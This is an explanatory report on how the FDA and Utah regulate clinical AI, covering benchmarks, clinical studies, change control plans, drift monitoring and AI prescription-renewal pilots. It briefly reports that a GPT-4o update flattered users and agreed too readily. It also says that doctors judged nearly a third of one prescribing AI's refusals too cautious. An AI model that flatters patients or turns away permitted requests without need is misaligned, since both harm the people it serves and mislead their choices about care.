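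A company would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The experts judging the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, a language model used as a judge would have to be equally independent. Using one would make it practical to grade tens of thousands of answers, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Human experts would therefore need to check a sample of the answers, including ones the judge had passed.

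Public tests are also a problem because a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. Independent organisations could keep secret test sets, and FDA asked for comments on this option.

The paper doesn't explain how to choose the pass mark. Lenz considers this a basic omission and argues that FDA should settle how to define a device's requirements before it discusses ways of testing them. Suppose a symptom checker gives the right advice in 950 of 1,000 cases. The 50 mistakes may be acceptable if they all send people with colds to a clinic, but not if 20 of them tell people having heart attacks to rest at home. The overall score is 95% either way, so the most dangerous errors need their own limit. Digital Health Insights also points out that human clinicians don't work under a strict limit on mistakes, so medicine has no existing number to copy.

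FDA would test the device as patients and clinicians will use it, not just the foundation model inside. The instructions a company gives the model, the documents it lets the model search and the screen that displays the answers can all change the result. A company that builds on someone else's model may know little about how the developer trained it. FDA therefore asks whether developers would voluntarily send it confidential files about their models, which it could consult when reviewing devices built on them. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement: the maker of a gel capsule can show FDA its recipe without showing the drug company. Sending FDA a file about a model would not authorise the model for any medical use.

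### From old records to a clinical study

Good benchmark results alone would not be enough. FDA also describes five forms of clinical confirmation, each more rigorous and riskier for patients than the last. Suppose a company has built a chatbot that tells people with new symptoms how urgently they need care.

In a retrospective evaluation, the company would run the chatbot on messages that real patients had sent to a clinic and compare its advice with the patients' eventual diagnoses. The company could add invented cases where real ones were scarce. This method is quick and harms nobody, but the chatbot can't get answers from the patients to its follow-up questions.

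Shadow deployment would suit a tool that drafts advice for a nurse, but the company would learn little from using it to test this chatbot, because conversations can't continue if patients never see the chatbot's answers.

The company could also hire standardised patients, who are actors trained to play someone with a particular illness. Medical schools have long used them to examine students. Actors can hold a real conversation without being at risk, but they have studied the case, whereas people in the British chatbot trial often left out important symptoms. A realistic script would need to leave some out too.

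Clinicians could instead judge the chatbot's advice in real cases, with or without knowing its source. Doctors who rated Penda's records in a similar way found fewer errors when officers had AI Consult, but the later trial did not show that patients did better. Expert approval is useful evidence of the quality of advice, but it is weaker evidence of the effect on health.

The most demanding option is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial, of patients who use the chatbot. According to Innolitics, FDA says that a device "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Skipping such a study is reasonable for a tool whose mistakes are minor or easy to spot. It would be hard to justify for a chatbot that tells people with chest pain to stay at home, because none of the other four methods shows what patients do with the advice.

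FDA also has to decide what to compare a device with, and the choice could determine the result. The law firm WSGR lists several possibilities, including a panel of qualified clinicians, typical clinical practice and the care a patient would receive without the device. A chatbot that gives the right advice 80% of the time would fail against clinicians who are right 90% of the time. It would look much better against people deciding for themselves, who chose the right action less than half the time in the British trial. That second comparison is fair if the chatbot's users have no access to a doctor, but not if a clinic plans to replace its nurses with the chatbot.

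If clinicians will use the device, FDA may assess the clinician and the AI together. Lenz sees little new in this, since makers of other devices already check that a product meets its specifications and works for its users. She expects it will be harder to decide how many patients to include and how to analyse the results. FDA concedes that some of these studies may be too small to measure traditional effectiveness endpoints.

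### What companies, clinicians and patients want

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the more than 500 comments gave widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and healthcare systems, supports the grid but doesn't want FDA to apply it to software that isn't legally a device. It warns that a badly judged framework could delay useful products or discourage investment. Innolitics wants companies to provide less evidence before sale and more afterwards, a proposal that a later section examines.

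Companies differ in how urgently they want rules. The chief executive of Aidoc, which makes radiology AI, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper and said that without leadership from FDA, companies could face a patchwork of regulations. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises the industry, said many companies were staying with products that FDA doesn't regulate because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

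Healthcare providers are concerned about who will be blamed. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is right about the model itself, which a small clinic has no means of examining, but less convincing about problems specific to one hospital or clinic. The Toronto team found its file-format problem by testing the model on new images at the hospital, and the maker of a finished product can't run such a test without the hospital's help.

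Kellie Owens, who studies medical ethics at New York University, divides the work in a similar way. She told MedTech Dive that companies should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a position general enough that most of the other groups could agree with it.

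Patient advocates are more worried about products the paper does not cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health, and said that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

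The competency tests in the discussion paper would suit a general assistant well. But a company that sells one without making medical claims would not have to run them unless FDA found that the product was a device or Congress changed the law.

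## What happens to an approval when the AI changes?

An aspirin tablet made today contains the same molecule as one made fifty years ago, so old trials of aspirin still apply. Drug companies do change their factories and methods, and FDA has guidance on comparability protocols, which are plans written in advance for showing that the drug is still the same after such a change. By contrast, a company that updates clinical AI usually wants it to perform differently.

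An AI product's approval is based on tests of one version under one set of conditions. The maker may then update the product, or a supplier may change the foundation model inside it. Even if the software stays the same, the patients and equipment around it can change, which researchers call drift.

### Changes by the maker, the supplier and the hospital

ScreenPoint Medical has updated Transpara since the MASAI breast screening trial, and the newer version scores some cancers differently. The trial tested only the older version, though its results may well still apply. If a version gave top scores to more mammograms, radiologists would also have to do more second readings.

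On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said afterwards that its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured excessive agreement. After an update like this, a health assistant built on the model might start agreeing with patients who wanted to stop their medicine, even though the assistant's maker had changed nothing. Makers can often use a dated version of a model that doesn't change, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

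Epic's sepsis model drifted in early 2020. As covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because covid made many patients critically ill, but staff couldn't tell from the number of alerts whether they were.

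Equipment changes can cause drift too. In a British breast screening programme, de Vries and colleagues (2023) found that the share of women a commercial AI would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, even though the AI itself had not changed.

### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, a maker must normally apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It only has to document smaller changes. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker seek permission for a list of significant changes when it first applies.

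FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a 2024 version with the same title. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers the De Novo route. FDA has drafted a similar policy for devices in general.

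A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make, how often it will make it, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The modification protocol sets out what data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, what results a new version must achieve, and how users will learn about it. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes in the impact assessment. For example, retraining might improve the average result but make the tool worse for older patients, so the protocol would need to include a separate test of the tool's performance for them.

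FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. The device must keep the same intended use, and in general it must also serve the same patients and conditions. For the pneumonia tool from earlier sections, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | How the maker could proceed |
|---|---|
| Retrain the tool on more X-rays | Put it in the plan |
| Accept images from another make of scanner | Put it in the plan |
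| Use a different threshold at some hospitals | Put it in the plan, with the local conditions that justify it |
| Detect lung cancer as well | Apply to FDA again |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the screen | Record the change |

Suppose the plan requires a new version to reach 90% sensitivity and 88% specificity on fresh X-rays. If the retrained tool reaches 93% sensitivity but only 85% specificity, the company can't release it under the plan, even if many doctors would accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cases. The company can try again or ask FDA to review it. If both results had met the standard, the company would have recorded them, updated the label and released the new version without sending anything to FDA first. A company that departs from its plan is generally breaking the law, and FDA can seize the product or go to court.

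FDA will also consider plans under which software updates itself, and suggests that makers set firm limits on how far such updates can go.

The standard in the plan should be a fixed minimum. If each version could be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could take the tool from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. A similar build-up happened along the chain of predicates behind the metal-on-metal hips, and Section 515C partly guards against this. A company that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its product with the version FDA authorised, not one the maker later updated under the plan. However, an updated version can become a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later application. FDA does not intend to re-examine the earlier updates at that point, although it does look at how the device now performs.

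### What UpDoc's plan allows

UpDoc's insulin software has an authorised plan for updates, whose one clear public limit is that the dosing rules must stay deterministic. UpDoc would have to apply again to replace the rules with a model that learned doses from patients' records and could give different doses for the same readings. A correction to how the software rounds doses would stay within the limit, but it would count as an update under the plan only if it were on the plan's list and passed the plan's tests.

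Replacing the language model that talks to patients would leave the dosing rules unchanged. But a new model might record patients' readings incorrectly more often, and the rules would then calculate the wrong dose even though they were working as designed. Because FDA's public documents don't mention the language model, outsiders can't tell whether the plan covers replacing it. The limit therefore protects the dosing rules, which are the most predictable part of the product, but may still allow changes to the language model, which is the least predictable.

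The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, how they will be tested and the results a new version must achieve, but companies can withhold trade secrets. A hospital may therefore know that a product can change but not know exactly how.

### When the supplier changes the model

PCCPs are harder to write for generative AI. A maker can plan to retrain its own model, but it can't describe in advance how a supplier will change a foundation model. Hall Render adds that changes to prompts, safety filters and the documents a model searches can also affect how a device performs. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering options for such changes, from a record in the company's files to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

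In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA suggests that the benchmarks a device passed before sale could serve as a baseline. After a change, the maker would rerun them and compare the results. This is much cheaper than a new trial, and it would catch a general decline in the abilities the benchmarks cover.

Comparing overall scores could miss a change in which patients get wrong answers. Suppose the old and new versions of a symptom checker both give the right advice in 950 of 1,000 cases. If they fail on different cases, 50 people who would have received good advice now receive bad advice, although the score is the same. The maker should compare the two versions case by case and examine any new dangerous errors most closely. A model can also pass its tests and still change in a way that nobody tested for, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

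The maker also has to know when the model changes. In October 2024 the consultancy Innolitics asked FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to detect a supplier changing its model without notice. Such a test is inexpensive, but it detects the change only after patients have used the new version for up to a day. A contract requiring the supplier to give notice would be safer. Using a model whose weights the maker can download would also be safer, because the supplier can't alter the maker's copy, though the maker may still know little about how the supplier trained the model.

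FDA's proposed master files would give reviewers some of the missing information. A supplier could send FDA confidential details of how its model was designed, where the training data came from, how the model is known to fail in healthcare and how it performs for different groups of patients. The supplier could also commit to announcing updates. One file could support many devices, so each device maker wouldn't have to seek the same information separately.

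The files would be voluntary, and the paper acknowledges that suppliers may have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical device makers are probably a small share of a large AI company's customers. A supplier that filed would have to prepare documents, trust FDA with its secrets and perhaps accept limits on how quickly it could update its model. Innolitics thinks suppliers might do it to attract device makers, because products built on a documented model would get through review more easily. That may persuade a supplier competing for healthcare business, but one that device makers already depend on has less reason to agree. FDA could strengthen the incentive by asking for more tests of devices built on undocumented models. The extra testing would fall first on the device makers, who remain responsible for showing that their products are safe.

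The lawyer Kayla Cristales told MedTech Dive that FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

### Monitoring when nobody knows the right answer

Existing rules deal better with updates than with drift. Lenz notes that a maker must retest a device after changing its design, but performance can decline without any such change. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device industry groups consider the existing controls sufficient. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told FDA that device rules do not yet fully account for drift. The AHA has the better argument, because makers must already investigate complaints, but users won't complain about a decline they haven't noticed.

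In 2025, FDA asked for comments on real-world monitoring. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a good plan would include ways to detect a change in performance, find its cause and correct it.

A drop in the tool's accuracy is hard to detect because the true diagnosis may take years to emerge, as with a cancer missed on a mammogram. If the patient moves away, the hospital may never learn the diagnosis. In the meantime, the hospital can track what goes into the tool, such as patients' ages, scanner models and the share of images the tool rejects. It can also track how many patients the tool flags and how often doctors follow its advice. A sudden change in any of these measures is a reason to investigate, but the tool can become less accurate even when they stay steady.

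Suppose a hospital takes 1,200 chest X-rays a month, of which 60 show pneumonia. At 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the pneumonia tool flags about 168 images, and chance alone can easily move that number between 144 and 192. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the tool would miss 12 pneumonias a month instead of six, but the number of flags would fall only to 162, a change too small for anyone to notice within the normal variation.

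The hospital therefore has to look for missed cases, for example by having radiologists recheck unflagged images. It must also decide how many misses should trigger an alarm. The table assumes that the hospital eventually finds every missed case.

| Misses in a month that trigger an alarm | False alarms if sensitivity is still 90% | Chance of an alarm each month if it has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|
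| 8 or more | One every 4 months | 93% |
| 10 or more | One every 14 months | 79% |
| 12 or more | One every 6 years | 55% |

The best threshold for an alarm depends on the action it triggers. Eight misses might be enough to justify having a radiologist check another 100 images, but switching the tool off should require stronger evidence. If a hospital tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, it will get about one false alarm a month, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

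Few researchers have published tests of such monitoring in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review that searched four databases up to February 2026, found only 18 relevant studies of clinical AI after its development, and only some of these monitored AI in live use. The evidence from live use came mainly from radiology and rich countries. The review did not systematically search regulators' databases or companies' documents, so it probably missed some unpublished monitoring by hospitals and manufacturers. It also found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting problems.

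### Why a good warning can look wrong

A tool that predicts a preventable event can seem to become less accurate because staff act on its warnings. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without early treatment, and misses ten others who will go into shock. While its warnings are hidden from staff, 40% of its flags are right and it catches 80% of cases. Once staff see the warnings and treat everyone flagged, only 20 of the 40 go into shock. In the records, 20% of the flags now look right and the tool appears to have caught 20 of 30 cases, or 67%, even though its predictions are as good as before.

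This is the reverse of the self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier, in which a harmful model kept looking accurate. Retraining can turn the apparent failure into a real one. If the maker trains a new version on these records, the new version will learn that the same warning signs carry half the risk. It may stop flagging such patients, and staff may then stop treating them early. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned of this problem in 2019.

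A hospital can avoid being misled by recording who received treatment and when, so that doctors can judge whether a flagged patient who stayed well had needed the treatment. Hiding the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients would be the clearest test, but it is hard to justify once staff believe the warnings save lives. Comparing death rates with those at hospitals that haven't yet adopted the tool gives weaker evidence but is easier to defend.

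### Why injury reports miss AI errors

Regulators depend heavily on reports from companies, doctors and patients to detect rare harms. FDA has collected drug reports in a database called FAERS and device reports in one called MAUDE. A drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning about it. A device maker normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Both systems miss many events, and neither records how many people used the product without trouble, so FDA can't calculate how common a harm is from the reports alone.

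Reports of drug side effects still work fairly well for unusual reactions. If several people develop a rare liver disease soon after starting the same pill, their doctors may suspect the pill, and FDA can check whether the disease appears more often with that drug than with others. AI errors rarely leave such a pattern. A pneumonia that the tool missed looks like one that a tired doctor missed, and the doctor may not know or record the tool's output.

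A wrong answer may not count as a malfunction. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten when it is working as designed, so its maker could reasonably decide that no single miss needs a report. If a patient is injured because a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, the injury may appear in the drug database as a reaction to the drug, with no mention of the chatbot.

In 2024, Handley and colleagues examined 429 device reports involving AI products. They judged that 108 might be related to the AI, but 148 did not contain enough information to tell. Reporting forms could include fields for the software's version, its output and whether the clinician followed that output. This would make the reports more useful, but only after someone suspected the software.

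### Testing again at every hospital

Youssef and colleagues argued in 2023 that hospitals should test AI on their own patients before using it and keep repeating the test. The British mammography study shows why. At the threshold set in advance, the AI would have recalled 48% of women, compared with the programme's usual rate of about 5%. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced the recall rate to 13%. Approval based on tests elsewhere would not have revealed the problem, and the software upgrade on the machines would later have required a second adjustment.

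The main argument against local testing is the burden it puts on small hospitals. A department that does only five chest X-rays a day would take more than 18 months to collect the roughly 2,800 needed to estimate the pneumonia tool's sensitivity, and the maker may have updated the tool by then. Someone also has to establish the right diagnosis for each patient. 24x7, a trade publication, reports that the AHA asked FDA to address the lack of resources at rural hospitals and hospitals that serve poor patients, and to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices.

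Thousands of separate tests would also produce some misleading results. If 1,000 hospitals tested a tool that worked equally well everywhere, about 50 would get a result outside the usual 95% range by chance, and some of those hospitals would change a threshold that was already right.

A small hospital could run a shorter test for serious failures only. For example, it could run the tool on 20 of its own X-rays that show pneumonia and require it to flag at least 16. A tool with 90% sensitivity would pass 96% of the time, but one whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would pass less than 1% of the time. This test could use stored images and would probably have caught a sharp drop in sensitivity caused by a new file format. It would also need X-rays from healthy patients to catch a tool that flags everyone, since the Toronto kidney model failed by labelling every kidney as obstructed. To detect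 smaller declines, hospitals with similar patients and scanners could pool their results, and the maker could pay for the analysis. Pooling can hide a problem at one site, so each hospital would still need the short test.

### Running the trial and the rollout together

In May 2025, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu proposed "dynamic deployment" in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which the trial and everyday use happen at the same time. The model keeps learning from new data and users' feedback, and researchers can step in if results get worse. Rosenthal and colleagues treat the model, its users and the way they work as one system, so a change in how doctors respond to warnings matters as much as a change in the software.

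Ten hospitals might start with a tested version of the pneumonia tool. Doctors would correct its mistakes, the company would retrain it each month, and researchers would compare patients' outcomes with those at hospitals without the tool. Such a trial could detect harm from an update or from drift soon after the harm began.

Frequent updates leave little evidence about any one version. Suppose 10,000 patients a month join a trial, half of them are treated with the tool, and the tool is updated monthly. Each version is then used for only 5,000 patients. If 10% of the comparison group die, researchers could reliably detect a version's benefit only if it cut deaths to about 8.4% or lower. They could pool the months to measure the effect of the whole programme, but the average could look good even if one version did badly.

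Retraining might also reinforce the system's mistakes. If doctors usually accept its flags, their acceptance will look like confirmation that the flags were right, even when they were wrong. To avoid this, researchers would need diagnoses from people who hadn't seen the system's output. They would also need to keep a comparison group for as long as the system kept changing, and hospitals in that group may not want to wait indefinitely for a tool that others are using. Patients may not realise that their ordinary care is part of an experiment.

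Small hospitals would find this even harder than local testing, because the trial needs data specialists, an ethics committee and independent monitors for as long as the product is in use. If only large teaching hospitals took part, the system would keep adapting to their patients and might get worse for patients elsewhere. A central team could run the trial for many small hospitals, but each would still have to send it reliable records and be able to turn the tool off quickly.

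## Can clinical AI be released before the evidence is complete?

Rosenthal and colleagues propose rolling trials, in which patients would use a product before anyone knew how well it worked. FDA has allowed this for some drugs since 1992, provided the company finishes the research afterwards. Utah and FDA are now trying looser versions of this arrangement with software, including AI that renews and writes prescriptions.

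### Accelerated approval

In the late 1980s an AIDS diagnosis usually meant death within a few years, and a trial that measured survival could take longer than many patients had to live. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access to experimental treatments.

FDA issued its accelerated approval rules in 1992. They let a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug seems better than existing treatments and good trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For HIV, the early surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, FDA can withdraw the approval.

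CD4 counts were an imperfect guide to survival. In the Concorde trial, which published its main results in 1994, people with HIV took the drug AZT either immediately or only once they became ill. Starting early raised their CD4 counts, but after three years about 8% of that group had died, compared with 6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The same FDA route also brought very good drugs to patients quickly, including some of the protease inhibitors of 1995 and 1996. As combinations containing these drugs came into use, the US death rate from HIV fell by almost half in a single year.

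Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer drugs, and their record is mixed. In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Scheffer Cliff examined 46 cancer uses that FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a benefit to patients for 20 of them. FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions rested on weaker evidence, such as another surrogate measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

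Many companies also finish their confirmatory trials late. In 2022 the inspector general of FDA's parent department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had trials past their original completion date. Once a drug is on sale, companies have little reason to hurry, and patients can get it without joining a trial that might give them a placebo.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long the process can take. FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011. American doctors were soon prescribing it, so the confirmatory trial recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the trial reported no benefit among about 1,700 women. The maker argued that the result might not apply to American women, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

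Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, in the same spending act that gave change control plans their legal basis. FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The company must report on the trial's progress every six months, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

### Utah lets AI renew and write prescriptions

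American states decide who may prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office signed its first agreement on prescriptions with the company Doctronic in October 2025. The terms appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

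Suppose a patient has run out of a blood pressure drug. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the old label or bottle. Doctronic's AI checks the photograph against a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription, for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

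Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its AI decides on a first prescription. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with non-severe acne can get creams and gels without an office visit. The AI examines photographs of the patient's face and picks from a fixed set of treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

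In both pilots, doctors check less as the AI's record grows:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

The order resembles the advice that followed the TGN1412 disaster, which was to expose a few people first and wait. Utah also keeps far better records than Merrell did when it handed out thalidomide. Companies report to the state every month and must tell regulators about a severe injury within 24 hours. After such an injury, doctors must again approve every prescription.

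The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different steps for pilots like Nolla's, with a much stricter test for moving on than reaching the hundredth patient. Two doctors must independently approve each early prescription, and the company can apply to move on only after the doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases.

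The office has also changed Doctronic's agreement. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. The office removed two drugs from the list of about 190 that the AI may renew. One was flecainide, which raised the death rate among heart attack survivors in the CAST trial, so a routine renewal could be dangerous for someone who had a heart attack after the original prescription. The original list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Wrongly renewing them can cause bleeding, and wrongly refusing to renew them can lead to a stroke.

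Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA's permission first. The software probably is a device, because the exemption for decision support doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or works without a health professional, and Nolla's AI will eventually do both. Doctronic's AI will also fall outside the exemption once it works alone. Utah says its agreements don't affect FDA's authority, so the decision is still FDA's.

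### What the first results measured

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months, when a doctor still approved every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

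The second review covered only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned, so it could only raise the figure and would miss any renewal the first doctor had wrongly approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They couldn't notice a worrying kidney test in another clinic's records if the AI never asked about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to those records a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's slides for its medical board list better record requirements and an independent evaluation among the pilot's improvements.

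According to the same slides, the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, since some disagreement is normal, but two doctors reading the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and the doctors thought 31% of those refusals were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the AI turns away unnecessarily, but it could also allow some renewals that the stricter version would have stopped. The doctors' earlier agreement with the AI would then be weaker evidence about the new version.

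About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

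Doctors' groups still objected to the pilot. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that without this check patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Officials refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that practising doctors had vetted the plan and that a doctor still approved every renewal.

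That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but not a basis for deciding when the second should begin. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, focused its criticism on that question in June. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish that an AI is safe to work independently. It wants independently validated evidence first, including on whether the AI misses important problems. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. If the reviewing doctors have this bias, their agreement will make the AI look safer than it is.

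### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose doctors check an AI's first 100 prescriptions and find no harmful errors. The true error rate could be zero, but 100 cases are too few to rule out a fairly high one. If the AI makes a harmful error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

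(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean cases | The true rate could still be | Harmful errors in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The error rate could therefore be as high as 3% at the end of Nolla's first stage and as high as 1.2% at the end of Doctronic's original first phase. If one harmful error occurs, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

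Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is. A hundred patients may be enough for an acne cream if the likely mistake would cause a few weeks of sore skin, and Nolla's fixed rules, which exclude pregnant patients among others, are meant to prevent more serious mistakes. For blood thinners, 3% would be far too high.

These figures assume that the reviewing doctors catch every harmful error. If they catch only half, the upper limit doubles, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 cases. The state could measure how much the doctors miss by mixing deliberately wrong prescriptions into their queue and stopping each one before it reached a pharmacy. If the doctors caught 40 of 50 such prescriptions, the limit after n clean cases would be about 3 ÷ (0.8n). Without a test like this, a long clean record might only mean that the doctors had stopped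 looking closely.

The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the ones already checked. Doctronic's first 250 patients could have been spread over about 190 drugs, little more than one patient per drug, so a problem with one of those drugs could easily have been missed. Advancing each group of medicines separately is an improvement, but the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic says many people come back for a second or third renewal. Three prescriptions for one person are weaker evidence than three for different people, because one wrong detail in that person's history could affect all three.

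Some harm also appears too late for the reviewer to see. A prescription renewal can look right when it is reviewed and still leave a patient on a drug that is slowly damaging their kidneys. Doctors would have to follow up with patients some months later to count such cases, and the software would have to stay the same in the meantime.

Reviewing a prescription after the patient has it still limits the damage, since a doctor who finds a mistake the same day can often stop the patient from taking the drug. The number of prescriptions doctors review also matters. Under Doctronic's agreement, doctors review all 1,000 patients in phase two. If they found no harmful errors, that would rule out a harmful error rate above 0.3%. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, and 100 reviews with no harmful errors would rule out only rates above 3%.

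Sampling works even less well when errors are rare. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a harmful error in one of every 200, or about five a month. A 5% sample has only a 22% chance of including any of that month's errors. After a year the chance reaches 95%, but by then the AI will have made about 60 errors. Doctors could find problems sooner by reading every renewal for the riskiest drugs and fewer of the rest.

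The two pilots measure how often the AI is wrong, but not how often doctors are. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If ordinary renewals contain more mistakes than the AI's, a 0.5% error rate might be an improvement, but neither pilot has a comparison group to show whether they do.

### TEMPO, FDA's own pilot

FDA is piloting a form of early release for digital health devices, with or without AI. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes recurring payments for managing long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer can ask FDA for enforcement discretion on requirements such as premarket review while its device is used under ACCESS.

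In return, the company collects data on how patients do and eventually applies for authorisation in the ordinary way. FDA first wants evidence that the device is adequately safe and a "reasonable expectation" that it could help. Devices that could pose a serious risk don't qualify, and a clinician must supervise the patient's treatment. FDA began taking applications in January 2026 and expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Its page on the pilot doesn't name any accepted manufacturers.

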